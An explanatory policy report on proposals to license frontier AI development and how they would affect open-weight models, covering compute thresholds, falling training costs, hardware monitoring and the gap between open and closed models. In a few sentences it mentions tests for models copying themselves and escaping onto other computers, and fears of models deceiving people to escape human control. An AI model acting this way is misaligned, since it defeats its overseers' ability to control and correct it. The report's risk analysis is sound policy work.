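# Licensing requirements for AI model development and their effect on open-source AI

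## What a license to develop AI would involve and what counts as an open model

A licensing requirement for AI would make it illegal to build or release certain models without government permission. Governments already require permission for new drugs, airliners and nuclear reactors, and since 2023 legislators, researchers and some AI companies have proposed the same for the most capable AI models. Such rules usually work against open models, whose files anyone can download, because a developer who has published a model can no longer control it, monitor its use or recall it. Some of this conflict may come from licensing itself and some from how particular rules are drafted.

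Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which is before Congress in December 2026, would require approval before anyone releases an advanced model. Two rival proposals would let the government block dangerous models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford report in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that Schiff's bill would in effect write into law what the Trump administration already does.

### Weights, training and fine-tuning

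The models in question are neural networks, programs that turn an input, such as a question, into an output by passing signals through many layers of simple units. Each connection between units has a number that strengthens or weakens the signal. These numbers are the model's weights, and together they determine the output. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison of AI laws from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes the weights as a strategic asset for the companies that own them.

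A new model starts with random weights and no abilities. Its developer runs huge quantities of text and other data through it on a cluster of thousands of specialized chips, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the model's predictions. For a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose model about as capable as the best of its day, this can take months. The result is a set of files, and anyone with those files and suitable hardware can run, copy or alter the model.

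Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that all this takes. For an ordinary language model, engineers estimate it with a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, which is a word or part of a word in the training data. A model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens of training data therefore needs about 6 × 10^11 × 10^13, or 6 × 10^24, operations. A run of 10^26 operations, a figure that recurs in American rules, is about 17 times larger.

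Anyone with a finished model's weights can fine-tune it, which means training it further on a small, specialized set of data, at a tiny fraction of the original cost. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Stanford University researchers who spent less than $600 in an attempt to recreate ChatGPT. They took LLaMA, a language model from Meta, and fine-tuned it on sample answers from one of OpenAI's models. Later research suggested that this method does not match the larger model's abilities, but it did turn a raw text predictor into an assistant that followed instructions. Fine-tuning can also remove behavior that the developer trained into the model, such as refusing requests for help with a weapon, because that behavior is stored in the weights like everything else the model has learned.

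### Open-weight and open-source models

Many developers of frontier models keep the weights on servers they own or rent. Customers reach the model through a chatbot or an API (application programming interface), which lets their own software send requests and receive answers. The developer can refuse a customer, read what customers send and receive, change the model at short notice or switch it off.

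An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Open-source AI, in the strict sense, also requires the developer to publish the code and information about the training data, and to let everyone use and change the model freely. In everyday speech people call both kinds "open source". Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write that most frontier models called open source are only open-weight, because their developers withhold the training pipeline and the data. Their guide, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, comes from the safety organization Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, and it treats openness as a spectrum that depends on what a developer releases and on what terms. In an older text, Anderljung and colleagues use "open-source" for any model that its developer makes freely available online, even with restrictions on its use, so their remarks about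 open source apply to open weights in general.

The weights matter most for a licensing rule because they let anyone run the model, while training data and code help other researchers study or reproduce it. Tse and colleagues point out that a company can open a closed model at any time but can't reverse the decision once it has published the weights. It also can no longer limit access to the model, monitor its use or roll back a bad release. They also find large benefits in open release, including outside scrutiny, cheaper research and less dependence on a handful of firms.

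### Government licenses, copyright licenses and lighter duties

Programmers already use the word "license" to mean a copyright license, which is permission from the owner of a work to its users and so nearly the reverse of a license to develop AI. Apache 2.0, which accompanies many open models, lets anyone use, change and pass on the work, even for profit, as long as they keep the required notices. Other copyright licenses are stricter. The Responsible AI License, for example, limits what people may use a model for. No official takes part in these arrangements, and if a user breaks the terms, the owner can complain or sue. That remedy can be of little use. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of LLaMA to researchers who applied for them, and within a week, Anderljung and colleagues recount, users had posted the weights on several websites in breach of the terms.

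A government license is permission from the state to the developer. It is independent of the license the developer grants to users of a model, such as Apache 2.0. A company could release a model under Apache 2.0 and still commit an offense if the law required a government license that it did not have. A regulator could also license a model that its developer never shares with anyone.

Registration is a weaker requirement than licensing, because a developer must tell the government about a model or training run but does not have to wait for an answer. Drafters do not always distinguish the two. The *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*, which Senator Blumenthal's office published in September 2023, calls for a "licensing regime", then asks companies to "register" with an oversight body, and then lists the conditions of a license. A requirement is best treated as licensing if an official can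 refuse permission. The framework was probably meant to give officials that power, since the same passage mentions auditing companies that seek licenses.

Liability makes a developer pay for harm after it has happened. Disclosure laws require developers to publish information. California's S.B. 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both from 2025, are mainly of this type. They require the developer of a very large model to publish its plan for preventing catastrophic harm, but the developer doesn't need approval to go ahead. A government may also give a regulator the power to stop a dangerous model without requiring a license for every model. Under such a power, a release is legal unless the regulator blocks it, whereas under a licensing law it is illegal until the regulator approves it.

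### One license from application to revocation

In *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (2024), Gregory Smith, a policy analyst at the RAND Corporation, divides the making of a frontier model into three stages: assembling the computing cluster, training the model, and deploying it. He shows how the government could require a license at each stage. His example is the partnership between Microsoft, which supplied the computers, and OpenAI, which used them to train ChatGPT.

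Microsoft would apply first, for a license approving its high-performance data centers as places where developers may train frontier models. Microsoft had already proposed something close to this in *Governing AI*, a white paper published in May 2023. An AI data center operator would have to show that it could meet standards for cybersecurity, physical security and safety, and possibly comply with export controls. It would also take on duties like a bank's to verify customers' identities and watch for suspicious transactions. Microsoft raised the possibility that operators would report any use of computing power that looks like a large training run, so that a regulator could check whether the customer has a license.

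OpenAI would then apply for a development license to train a new model in one of the approved centers. Under Microsoft's version, it would notify the regulator before a large training run and pass several checkpoints along the way. Smith would have the developer measure the model's abilities at regular intervals during training. Once the model was finished, OpenAI would apply again to release it to customers, and the regulator would review the test results and what the company had done about any problems they revealed.

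A license to develop AI would last only as long as the holder met its terms. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wanted an agency that could both grant and revoke licenses, and Anderljung and colleagues compare this with banking, where supervisors can withdraw a firm's authorization to operate. If OpenAI lost its license for a model on Microsoft's servers, it would close the chatbot and the API, and the public could no longer use the model. A developer can't cut off access in this way once people have downloaded a model's weights.

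Smith also describes two alternatives to three separate licenses. One is a single license that a developer obtains before work begins and must maintain throughout. The other covers only deployment, and the regulator would refuse it if the developer had trained the model carelessly. Anderljung and colleagues note that the law could license either the company or the particular activity. They and Smith both doubt that a check at release is enough, since a thief can steal a model during training. Anderljung and colleagues add that companies use models internally, and try them out on a small scale, well before public launch.

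A licensing system would need an agency to run it. Smith considers the Commerce Department, which has experience with export controls on chips, and the Energy Department, which has national laboratories and long experience guarding nuclear secrets, but says neither fits neatly. Microsoft and Altman preferred a new agency. Whichever agency is chosen, Smith thinks it will need the kind of technical staff the federal government lacks and will have to be able to act quickly.

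### The usual conditions

The proposals differ in detail, but much the same conditions come up in most of them:

- The developer protects the weights against theft and leaks. Smith mentions limits on who can reach the model, programs against insider threats, and protections in the hardware. Microsoft observed that many experts consider secrecy of the weights essential to security.
- The developer tests the model for dangerous abilities, and outsiders test it too. Altman's example was a test of whether a model can copy itself and escape onto other computers.
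- The developer adds safeguards in proportion to what the tests find. Anderljung and colleagues describe a scale that runs from release without restrictions, through release with extra training to refuse risky requests, to no release at all.
- After release, the developer monitors the model. In Smith's account this can mean checking what users type and what the model answers.
- The developer reports serious incidents to the regulator. The Blumenthal-Hawley framework makes an incident-reporting program a condition of the license, along with risk management, testing before deployment and rules for handling data.

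None of these duties depends on licensing. CSIS found security measures in nearly all of the nine state bills, international codes and company proposals it compared, and incident reporting in many. New York's law requires incidents to be reported within 72 hours. Under a licensing system, an official would also decide in advance whether the developer has done enough. That decision would rely heavily on testing, and Smith conceded in January 2024 that the science of evaluating AI models was still in its infancy. Secrecy and monitoring pose a different problem because they depend on the model staying on servers the developer controls.

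### Drugs, aircraft and nuclear plants

People who propose AI licensing usually have an existing regulator in mind, and Mark and Scher (2025) review the three most common candidates in *Governing AI R&D*. They use "approval regulation" for a system in which a company must demonstrate safety before it may develop or market a product. They see three points at which the state could apply it to AI: training, the release of weights, and access through an API, so releasing a model openly could require its own approval.

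The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) follows a drug through several steps. A company finds a promising compound, studies it in the laboratory, tests it on people in clinical trials and submits the results for review. Monitoring for harm continues after approval. Mark and Scher value the repeated contact between company and regulator, which makes surprises at the end less likely. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and AI entrepreneur who testified beside Altman in 2023, also leaned toward this model because the applicant has to show that the benefits outweigh the harms.

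Aircraft need two main approvals from the Federal Aviation Administration. A type certificate approves the design, including its component parts, and a production certificate then allows the manufacturer to build more aircraft to that design. Even for test flights, experimental aircraft need a special certificate and must fly under special restrictions. Anderljung and colleagues rely on that last rule because it shows the state licensing something that looks like mere research and development.

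A company needs a permit from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to build a nuclear plant and a license to operate it. The plant must have features that prevent accidents. Mark and Scher suggest similar safeguards for AI, such as keeping the computers that hold a model disconnected from outside networks and making the weights hard to extract.

The comparison with aircraft is weakest when it comes to copies. A production certificate makes sense because someone has to manufacture each additional aircraft in a factory that an inspector can visit, whereas anyone can copy an open model by downloading it. Anderljung and colleagues cite a less familiar precedent that comes closer, the American program for dangerous pathogens and toxins. It requires most people who possess, use or transfer the listed agents to register, undergo security checks and accept inspections. But for AI, a rule based on possession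 would cover everyone who downloads the weights.

### Where the proposal came from in 2023

Licensing entered American politics at a Senate hearing on May 16, 2023, six months after the launch of ChatGPT. Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses which rules they would make if they had the power. Altman first proposed a new agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). Marcus asked for an FDA-style safety review before any product reaches a hundred million people, and for a monitoring agency that could recall it. Christina Montgomery of IBM disagreed with this approach and wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the underlying technology.

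The same morning, Altman told Senator Jon Ossoff that a new law should not hold back small companies, researchers or open-source models. Altman proposed requiring a license only for models above some threshold of training compute or, better, for models with certain dangerous abilities. Below that threshold, Altman said, "we don't wanna stop our open source community". Altman also told another senator that the scheme was meant for much more powerful systems than those of 2023. The proposal would protect open models only while they stay behind the frontier, and it leaves unanswered what should happen when one crosses the threshold.

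Microsoft endorsed Altman's call nine days later with a more specific proposal. It would have required a license to train powerful models and allowed their deployment only for permitted uses, in licensed data centers, with monitoring afterwards. In its white paper, Microsoft stressed that other firms could qualify as operators and that developers could build their own licensed centers. It also said the rules were meant to cover only a small number of very advanced models. Still, the data center requirement is incompatible with releasing a covered model for anyone to run on any computer.

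*Frontier AI Regulation* followed in July, with contributors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft as well as universities and research institutes. It made the fullest case for licensing, though cautiously. Anderljung and colleagues presented licensing as one of several ways to enforce safety standards, justified only for the riskiest activities and where other approaches look inadequate, and they warned that licensing the models of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the danger. They called open release potentially an important public good, but thought it might be prudent to hold back the most dangerous abilities of frontier models until there was a safe way to deploy them, much as security researchers keep a software flaw quiet until the maker has fixed it. They also quoted Jason Matheny, then RAND's chief executive, who was blunter and wanted a licensing regime partly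 so that tools above a certain size and capability "can't be freely shared around the world".

Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who had led the May hearing, released their framework in September. It named GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, as an example of what the oversight body should cover, so it applied to models well below the future systems Altman had described. It contained no exception for open models. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks* (2024), from Senator Reed's office, describes a later plan by four other senators that kept the three stages, with federal oversight of hardware, development and deployment for only the largest and most advanced models.

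None of these plans became law. CSIS reviewed the field in mid-2026 and found that the strictest state proposals had also failed, and that the bills that passed mostly required developers to document and publish their existing safety practices.

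## Deciding whether licensing would achieve its aim

Licensing is worth its drawbacks only if it keeps dangerous models from people who would misuse them, or delays their access long enough to matter. Whether it can do so depends largely on how fast training gets cheaper and how far open models lag behind closed ones. Researchers know far more about both in December 2026 than the senators who questioned Altman did in 2023.

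### The case for permission in advance

Supporters of licensing want to prevent harms for which fines and lawsuits would come too late. Anderljung and colleagues mention models that could carry out catastrophic cyberattacks, escape human control by deceiving people, or help an amateur make a biological weapon. A court can't undo an epidemic, and the company responsible couldn't pay for the damage.

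Developers also don't know beforehand what a model will be able to do. A model's average error falls smoothly as training compute grows, but particular skills, such as unscrambling words or answering questions in Farsi, sometimes appear suddenly. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge that researchers dispute how real these jumps are. It is clearer that users keep finding new abilities after a model is released. For example, they found that existing models gave better answers when asked to reason step by step. A developer may therefore discover that a model is dangerous only after releasing it. If it has already published the weights, it can't take them back. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced models, describes the resulting risk of misuse as "persistent and irreversible".

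Some of the danger arises earlier, during training. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that a developer saves many copies of the weights during this period and spreads them over many chips. The weights of the top open models take up only about a terabyte, and nobody can prove to a rival government that every copy is gone. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a small cluster can run the finished model. A government that wants control is therefore much better off acting before training is complete, while there are still few places to watch. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and wants governments to keep the option of halting AI development. *The Closing Window* proposes a ban on training above a certain amount of compute rather than a license, but Barnett notes that slowing or steering AI takes much the same monitoring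 as stopping it.

In 2023 most of this was a forecast. The evidence since then is strongest for cybersecurity. AISI has tested models' hacking skills since 2023, and in April 2026 it saw some of the largest jumps so far, in two closed models called Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. It also tested GLM-5.2, an open model from Z.AI, on a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A complete attack took 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 didn't complete the attack, but it got as far as the best closed models from seven months earlier. The simulated network had no active defenders. *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, a guest commentary published by AI Frontiers in August 2025, argued that even the best models gave bad actors "only negligible advantages", which is now hard to maintain for hacking. The claim remains unsettled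 for biological weapons, since AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from these tests.

A model's danger does not by itself justify licensing. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, argues that a general-purpose model is like a computer or a pen, in that no test can show that nobody will ever do harm with it. He would have the law regulate risky uses and protect the places where harm can happen, such as chemical laboratories. The paper he was criticizing, *Frontier AI Regulation* by Anderljung and colleagues, had argued that rules for particular industries would probably miss some of the worst risks, partly because criminals are harder to regulate than companies in safety-critical industries. Howard objects that the paper assumes this without examining it. The disagreement is partly about whether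 society can block a given harm after a model has been developed. With engineered pathogens this may be possible to some extent, because an attacker needs to get DNA from somewhere, and both sides want controls at that point. *Frontier AI Regulation* asks companies that make DNA to order to screen for dangerous sequences, and Howard discusses securing the machines that print it. Attacks that use stolen passwords or unpatched software have no single point where they could be blocked.

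### Falling costs and the need for surveillance

Someone who plans to misuse an AI model can train one without applying for a license, so the government needs a way to find unlicensed training. In their newsletter essay *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) expect this to fail. Training a powerful model takes a great deal of computing, so data centers could report customers who use more than a certain amount. But as chips and algorithms improve, the computing needed for any given level of ability keeps falling. Officials would have to watch smaller and smaller customers and get the cooperation of more and more countries, until too many people could afford the training for anyone to police them. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that licensing would "at most, buy a few years of time".

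Narayanan and Kapoor's cost figures are now dated. They write that the cost of training an image-recognition program to the same standard fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, which means it halved about every 15 months. They also cite Falcon, then one of the best open language models, whose developers used 384 chips for 60 days, or about 553,000 chip-hours. At the cloud prices they quote, $1.44 to $4.10 per chip-hour, training would have cost between $0.8 million and $2.3 million. Their estimate of less than $1 million fits only the lower end of that range, though they note that bulk buyers usually pay less than the hourly rate. Many companies could have afforded even the higher amount.

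Estimates for language models since then are much higher. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses a figure of about threefold a year, so a model that needed 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 in 2024. A 2026 newsletter from Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, gives its author's best guess as tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. The highest estimate is in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each of a series of capability levels, MIRI tracked the least compute that any model had needed to reach it between 2023 and 2025. This minimum fell by a factor of 16 or 60 a year, depending on how the results were combined.

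These rates determine how long a license can hold. Suppose a government can police every developer who can afford to train a certain dangerous model today, but can't police people with a hundredth of that budget. If the compute required falls by a factor r each year, the time until they can train it too is

years of delay = log 100 ÷ log r

| Estimate | Yearly fall | Halving time | Years for a hundredfold fall |
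|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition, 2012–2019 (Narayanan and Kapoor) | 1.7× | 15 months | 8.5 |
| Language models (*Mechanisms to Verify*) | 3× | 8 months | 4.2 |
| Best guess in 2026 (Epoch AI) | 10× | 4 months | 2.0 |
| Catching up, 2023–2025, lower figure (MIRI) | 16× | 3 months | 1.7 |
| Catching up, 2023–2025, higher figure (MIRI) | 60× | 2 months | 1.1 |

The language-model rows don't account for hardware getting cheaper, which would shorten the times a little more. At the pace in Narayanan and Kapoor's own example, licensing would have caused a delay of more than eight years, a long time in AI. The later estimates reduce the delay to the few years Narayanan and Kapoor predicted, or less.

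All of these figures are shaky. Epoch AI's author calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" because companies rarely disclose their training compute and some developers tune their models to do well on benchmarks. Small developers may also get less than the full benefit. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help larger training runs more. One was the switch to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. In the experiments that Epoch AI recounts, the transformer was about 6 times as efficient as its predecessor on a tiny training run and 26 times as efficient on a run 30 times larger. If much of the measured progress depends on scale in this way, costs will fall more slowly for someone with a small cluster than the table implies. However, the experiments were very small, and the conclusion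 depends on extrapolating far beyond them.

Better training data has the opposite effect. One method is distillation, or training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers, as the Stanford researchers did with LLaMA. In an early case that Epoch AI cites, the distilled model kept 97% of the original's abilities using 3% of the compute. A licensed company that sells access to its best model may therefore help unlicensed developers catch up, even if it guards the weights well.

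Barnett accepts most of this but wants far stricter rules than Narayanan and Kapoor do. If algorithms keep improving, the legal limit on training has to come down and inspectors have to look at ever smaller clusters. If a single consumer chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, control through computing power would probably be infeasible. Barnett therefore thinks governments would also need to restrict some AI research to hold development back for more than a few months. People on opposite sides of the licensing debate thus agree that licenses become less effective as costs fall, but disagree about whether tighter restrictions are an acceptable remedy.

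Falling costs would defeat a license meant to deny a certain ability to everyone forever, but they are less of a problem for a more modest kind of license. A regulator may only want to examine each new frontier model before anyone else has one like it. For that, it needs to deal with only the few leading developers, whose training runs are still enormous and hard to hide. Narayanan and Kapoor allowed that covering only the most powerful models was "perhaps" more feasible. How much the examination would achieve depends on how soon others catch up.

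### How closely open models follow closed ones

Using an index that combines many benchmarks, Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models were three months behind the best closed ones on average. Its estimate for the first months of 2026 was four months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, uses a different index and finds, for each open model, the first day a public closed model had the same score. On December 3, 2026, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and the closed frontier had passed its score 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. By this measure, several flagship open releases since 2024 were roughly two to six months behind at launch.

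For hacking, the gap is somewhat wider. AISI put it at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's October analysis for Epoch AI, found a gap of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, Z.AI's successor to GLM-5.2. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced models for the US Commerce Department, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the best cyber abilities of any open model at its release but was still "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models. This is compatible with a gap of some months, since closed models improved so much in the spring of 2026. AISI cautions that its figure doesn't show whether open models will repeat those improvements.

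Raschka notes that companies may have had private models with the same scores earlier, so the gap between when a model exists and when anyone can download its equal is probably longer than these figures show. This matters because a development license would apply to models before their release.

Open developers also catch up with less compute. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, less than six months after GPT-5 came out, and it scored 148 on Epoch AI's index, against 150 for GPT-5. Epoch AI estimates that K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train and, much more speculatively, that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10^25, or about 11 times as many. A rule that identifies dangerous models by their training compute could easily miss a model that catches up this way.

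### Weights from other countries

Most of the leading open models now come from China. In the Harvard lecture *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) gives a timeline of important open releases. Nine of the ten between January 2025 and August 2026 are Chinese, and the tenth is OpenAI's gpt-oss.

An American law could forbid American companies to host unlicensed Chinese weights or build products on them, and large firms with lawyers would probably comply. But it couldn't make Moonshot apply for a US license or take a model down. Congress could also penalize people who download the weights, and the AI Frontiers commentator complains that some bills would have made downloading a crime. But the files are easy to copy, and the people a license is supposed to stop are the least likely to obey.

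Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, goes further and argues that restrictions in one country make matters worse. Gomes, who advises a regional government in Brazil, expects people who lose access to approved models to turn to foreign providers and to copies on their own machines, where nobody can audit them. The evidence Gomes cites is indirect. In one survey, 69% of organizations knew or suspected that employees were using forbidden AI tools, and a smuggling ring moved at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips in about seven months. These examples show that people get around rules about AI, but not that licensing model developers would increase total misuse, because some people would give up or settle for something weaker.

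A stronger version of the foreign objection concerns American open models. The best Chinese open model in December 2026 is about three months ahead of the best American one. If the government refused Amazon a license to release Ergo, anyone who wanted a model that good could download a better one from Moonshot. The refusal would somewhat hurt American users and researchers and deny criminals very little.

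The leading closed models are American and still some months ahead, so American regulators can influence when a new ability first appears in public, but they can't decide how long Chinese developers take to publish something similar. Barnett wants to address that through an agreement between the United States and China that would let each inspect the other's data centers. Barnett cites the START treaties as a precedent, since Washington and Moscow accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. Barnett concedes that world leaders are unlikely to accept anything like it today, though they might if they came to fear a catastrophe.

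### Monitoring the companies that supply computing power

Supporters of licensing expect to find secret training runs by monitoring hardware, which is much scarcer than programmers or data. A handful of factories make nearly all advanced AI chips, and a fairly small number of large data centers hold most of the world's AI computing power. According to figures Gomes cites, about three quarters of the capacity of large AI clusters is in the United States and 15% in China.

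Officials have several options. One of the lighter ones is Microsoft's proposal that data centers verify their customers' identities and report large training runs. Barnett would add ownership records for existing chips and location-verifying devices in new ones. Governments could also discourage chip sales to small buyers and encourage those buyers to rent time in large data centers, which would preserve their access to computing power while keeping the hardware where inspectors can find it.

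A regulator could use reports from data centers to check what developers tell it. It could compare the large runs in those reports with the licenses it has issued, and ask about any that don't match. This should work well against a company that misjudges the rules or hopes nobody will notice. It works better for training than for anything else because frontier training runs are so large.

Determined developers could evade licensing. Howard pointed out in 2023 that volunteers could pool their home computers over the internet, as they had done for scientific projects such as Folding@home, and that gaming computers used the same kind of chip as AI. Barnett takes this possibility seriously, since both big companies and small groups keep publishing better methods for training across separate sites. The countermeasures Barnett lists include limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters and having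 internet providers look for suspicious traffic patterns. Howard feared that enforcement would end with surveillance of everybody's personal computers. Such surveillance isn't necessary while frontier training needs big data centers, but it becomes harder to avoid as the cost of training falls.

Monitoring adds almost nothing once weights are public, because inspectors who can spot 10,000 chips working together for months have little chance of spotting a few that run a downloaded model. Gomes and others therefore propose building controls into the chips themselves, which would also affect the use of models already in circulation.

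### The value of a delay

Narayanan and Kapoor consider "a few years" too small a benefit. Supporters can accept the estimate and still think licensing is worthwhile if society uses the time to prepare. AISI calls the gap between closed and open models preparation time. Defenders with access to the best closed systems can look for weaknesses and fix them before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards.

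This defense of licensing depends on how fast defenders are. Epoch AI's research list, *Open-weight models*, includes a finding from October 2026 about the Firefox browser. Its makers had published the code for some security fixes but hadn't yet sent users the update. Before they did, GLM-5.3 worked out from the fixes how to attack the unprotected versions, for roughly $1,000 each. So a defender can find and repair a flaw first and still leave users exposed until the repair reaches them. A few months is ample time for a browser that updates itself. A critic of open release says in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that ransomware gangs can change tactics in a week but hospitals can't.

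Howard and other supporters of open models answer that delay also hurts people who defend computer systems, because many of them rely on open models. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during a break-in. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. The same critic thinks this is overstated. It would help to know how many organizations depend on open models for defense and how many of them could use a closed model instead. Hugging Face is a technology company with unusual expertise, so its one success is weak evidence about organizations such as hospitals.

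Open models already trail closed ones by several months without any licensing law, so the benefit of licensing is only the extra delay it causes. Licensing an American open model would add almost no delay as long as equally good Chinese weights are available. Licensing a closed frontier model could add a real delay, because developers in other countries would also start later if they learn by using the model and copying what it does, but the length of that delay is a guess. Delay would also be more useful against some dangers than others. Software companies can fix a flaw in weeks, while Howard expects that securing every machine that prints DNA would be a big job, though a smaller one than restricting the world's computers.

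### Concentration and capture

Even effective licensing might do harm by concentrating control of powerful AI. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that when thousands of products rely on the same model, as they already did on GPT-3.5 in 2023, anyone who finds a weakness in it can attack all of them. If every employer screens résumés with the same system, a candidate it rejects once may be rejected everywhere. The developer of a widely used model also gains influence over what people can discuss with a chatbot and what opinions they hear from it.

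Howard worries more about power than about shared faults. People inside an AI company can study a model's inner workings, retrain it and use it without restrictions, while everyone else can use it only through a chat window. Howard argues that if AI becomes very powerful, the insiders will have an advantage that no society can tolerate for long, and that this advantage will grow because they can use the full model to build the next one. Outsiders would then have a strong incentive to steal the weights or get hired by the company. Governments and big companies could train their own models. In 2023, Howard put the cost at about $100 million, which any of the world's 2,000 largest firms could have paid. But under a licensing law they couldn't freely publish those models, so the public would still lack full access.

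Supporters of licensing usually reply that it would cover only a handful of firms with the resources to comply. Altman and Microsoft both said in 2023 that their proposals were meant only for very advanced models, and Anderljung and colleagues suggest subsidies for smaller developers that do fall under the rules. This is a good answer to the fear that paperwork would overwhelm startups and university laboratories. It is a weaker answer to Howard's objection, because those few firms are the ones that worry Howard. The number of firms covered might not stay small either. If the rule applies to a fixed level of ability, more developers will reach it every year as training gets cheaper. If the threshold rises as the leading models improve, the group stays small, but the rule stops covering abilities that were alarming a year or two before.

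Training frontier models is so expensive that only a few companies would do it with or without a license, as AI Frontiers' commentator admits. Requiring a license to train may therefore barely change the number of developers. Requiring one to publish weights matters more, because everyone else relies on open models to inspect and modify AI close to the frontier. By August 2025, according to the same commentary, developers had shared more than 160,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models and 140,000 of Meta's Llama. Open models also compete on price. In AISI's tests, a long hacking exercise cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. A law that allowed training but rarely allowed publication would threaten most of these benefits for the most advanced models, though older open models would remain. Low prices also help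 attackers, however, so the same figures support the case for restricting publication.

Narayanan and Kapoor also see the campaign for licensing as regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. OpenAI's chief executive did ask for licenses, and Howard notes that *Frontier AI Regulation* had many contributors with ties to OpenAI or Google. These interests are a reason to read the proposal carefully, but they don't show that the danger is invented. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge that regulation can strengthen incumbents, and that a regulator that knows less than the companies it supervises is easy to capture. They suggest waiting periods before officials may work for those companies, regular rotation of staff, independent experts, and a say for many different groups when the agency writes its rules. Such measures could make an agency harder to capture,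 but even an honest licensing board would still have the power that troubles Howard, which is to decide who may build the most capable models.

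## Deciding which models and which people need a license

A licensing law has to make clear to developers whether it applies to them, preferably before they spend millions of dollars on training. Drafters have mostly proposed four tests: the compute used in training, the abilities of the finished model, the cost of training, and the size of the developer. Open developers tend to have smaller budgets than the leading closed companies and to get more capability from the same amount of compute, so the choice of test largely determines how many of them need a license.

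### Training compute

Laws about frontier models most often define them by compute, according to *What Are Frontier AI Models*, a brief from the Washington think tank Third Way. A developer can estimate compute in advance, and the data center that supplies the chips can check the estimate. The EU AI Act puts general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations under extra scrutiny, and President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report training runs above 10^26. Neither rule requires a license, but the two numbers help show which open models a license threshold would cover.

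Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from July 2024, is a simple case. It has 405 billion weights, uses all of them for every token, and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. At six operations per weight per token, that makes

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

Most large open models since then are "mixtures of experts". Their weights are divided into blocks, called experts, and only a few blocks process each token. *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that Moonshot's model of the same name, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights but uses only 104 billion per token. The estimate has to use the smaller number because the unused weights add no computation. V4-Pro, the largest model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion weights per token and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports that Moonshot's older model used 32 billion weights per token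 and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens.

| Model | Weights used per token | Training tokens | Operations | Compared with 10^25 | Compared with 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 3.8 times | 38% |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | 104 billion | 33 trillion (assumed) | 2.1 × 10^25 | 2.1 times | 21% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | 97% | 10% |
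| Kimi K2 (2025) | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | 30% | 3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (2026) | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 | 25% | 2.5% |

The row for Kimi K3 assumes it trained on as much data as V4-Pro. It would pass 10^25 at about 16 trillion tokens, only slightly more than Kimi K2 used, so it is probably above that threshold. It would have needed 160 trillion tokens to reach 10^26.

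V4-Pro falls 3% short of 10^25 operations, but the formula covers only the main training run. DeepSeek then trained the model further on particular skills, which could easily push the total over the threshold. A law therefore has to define which operations count. A threshold based on weights instead of operations would give a very different result, since both Kimi K3 and V4-Pro have several times as many weights as Llama.

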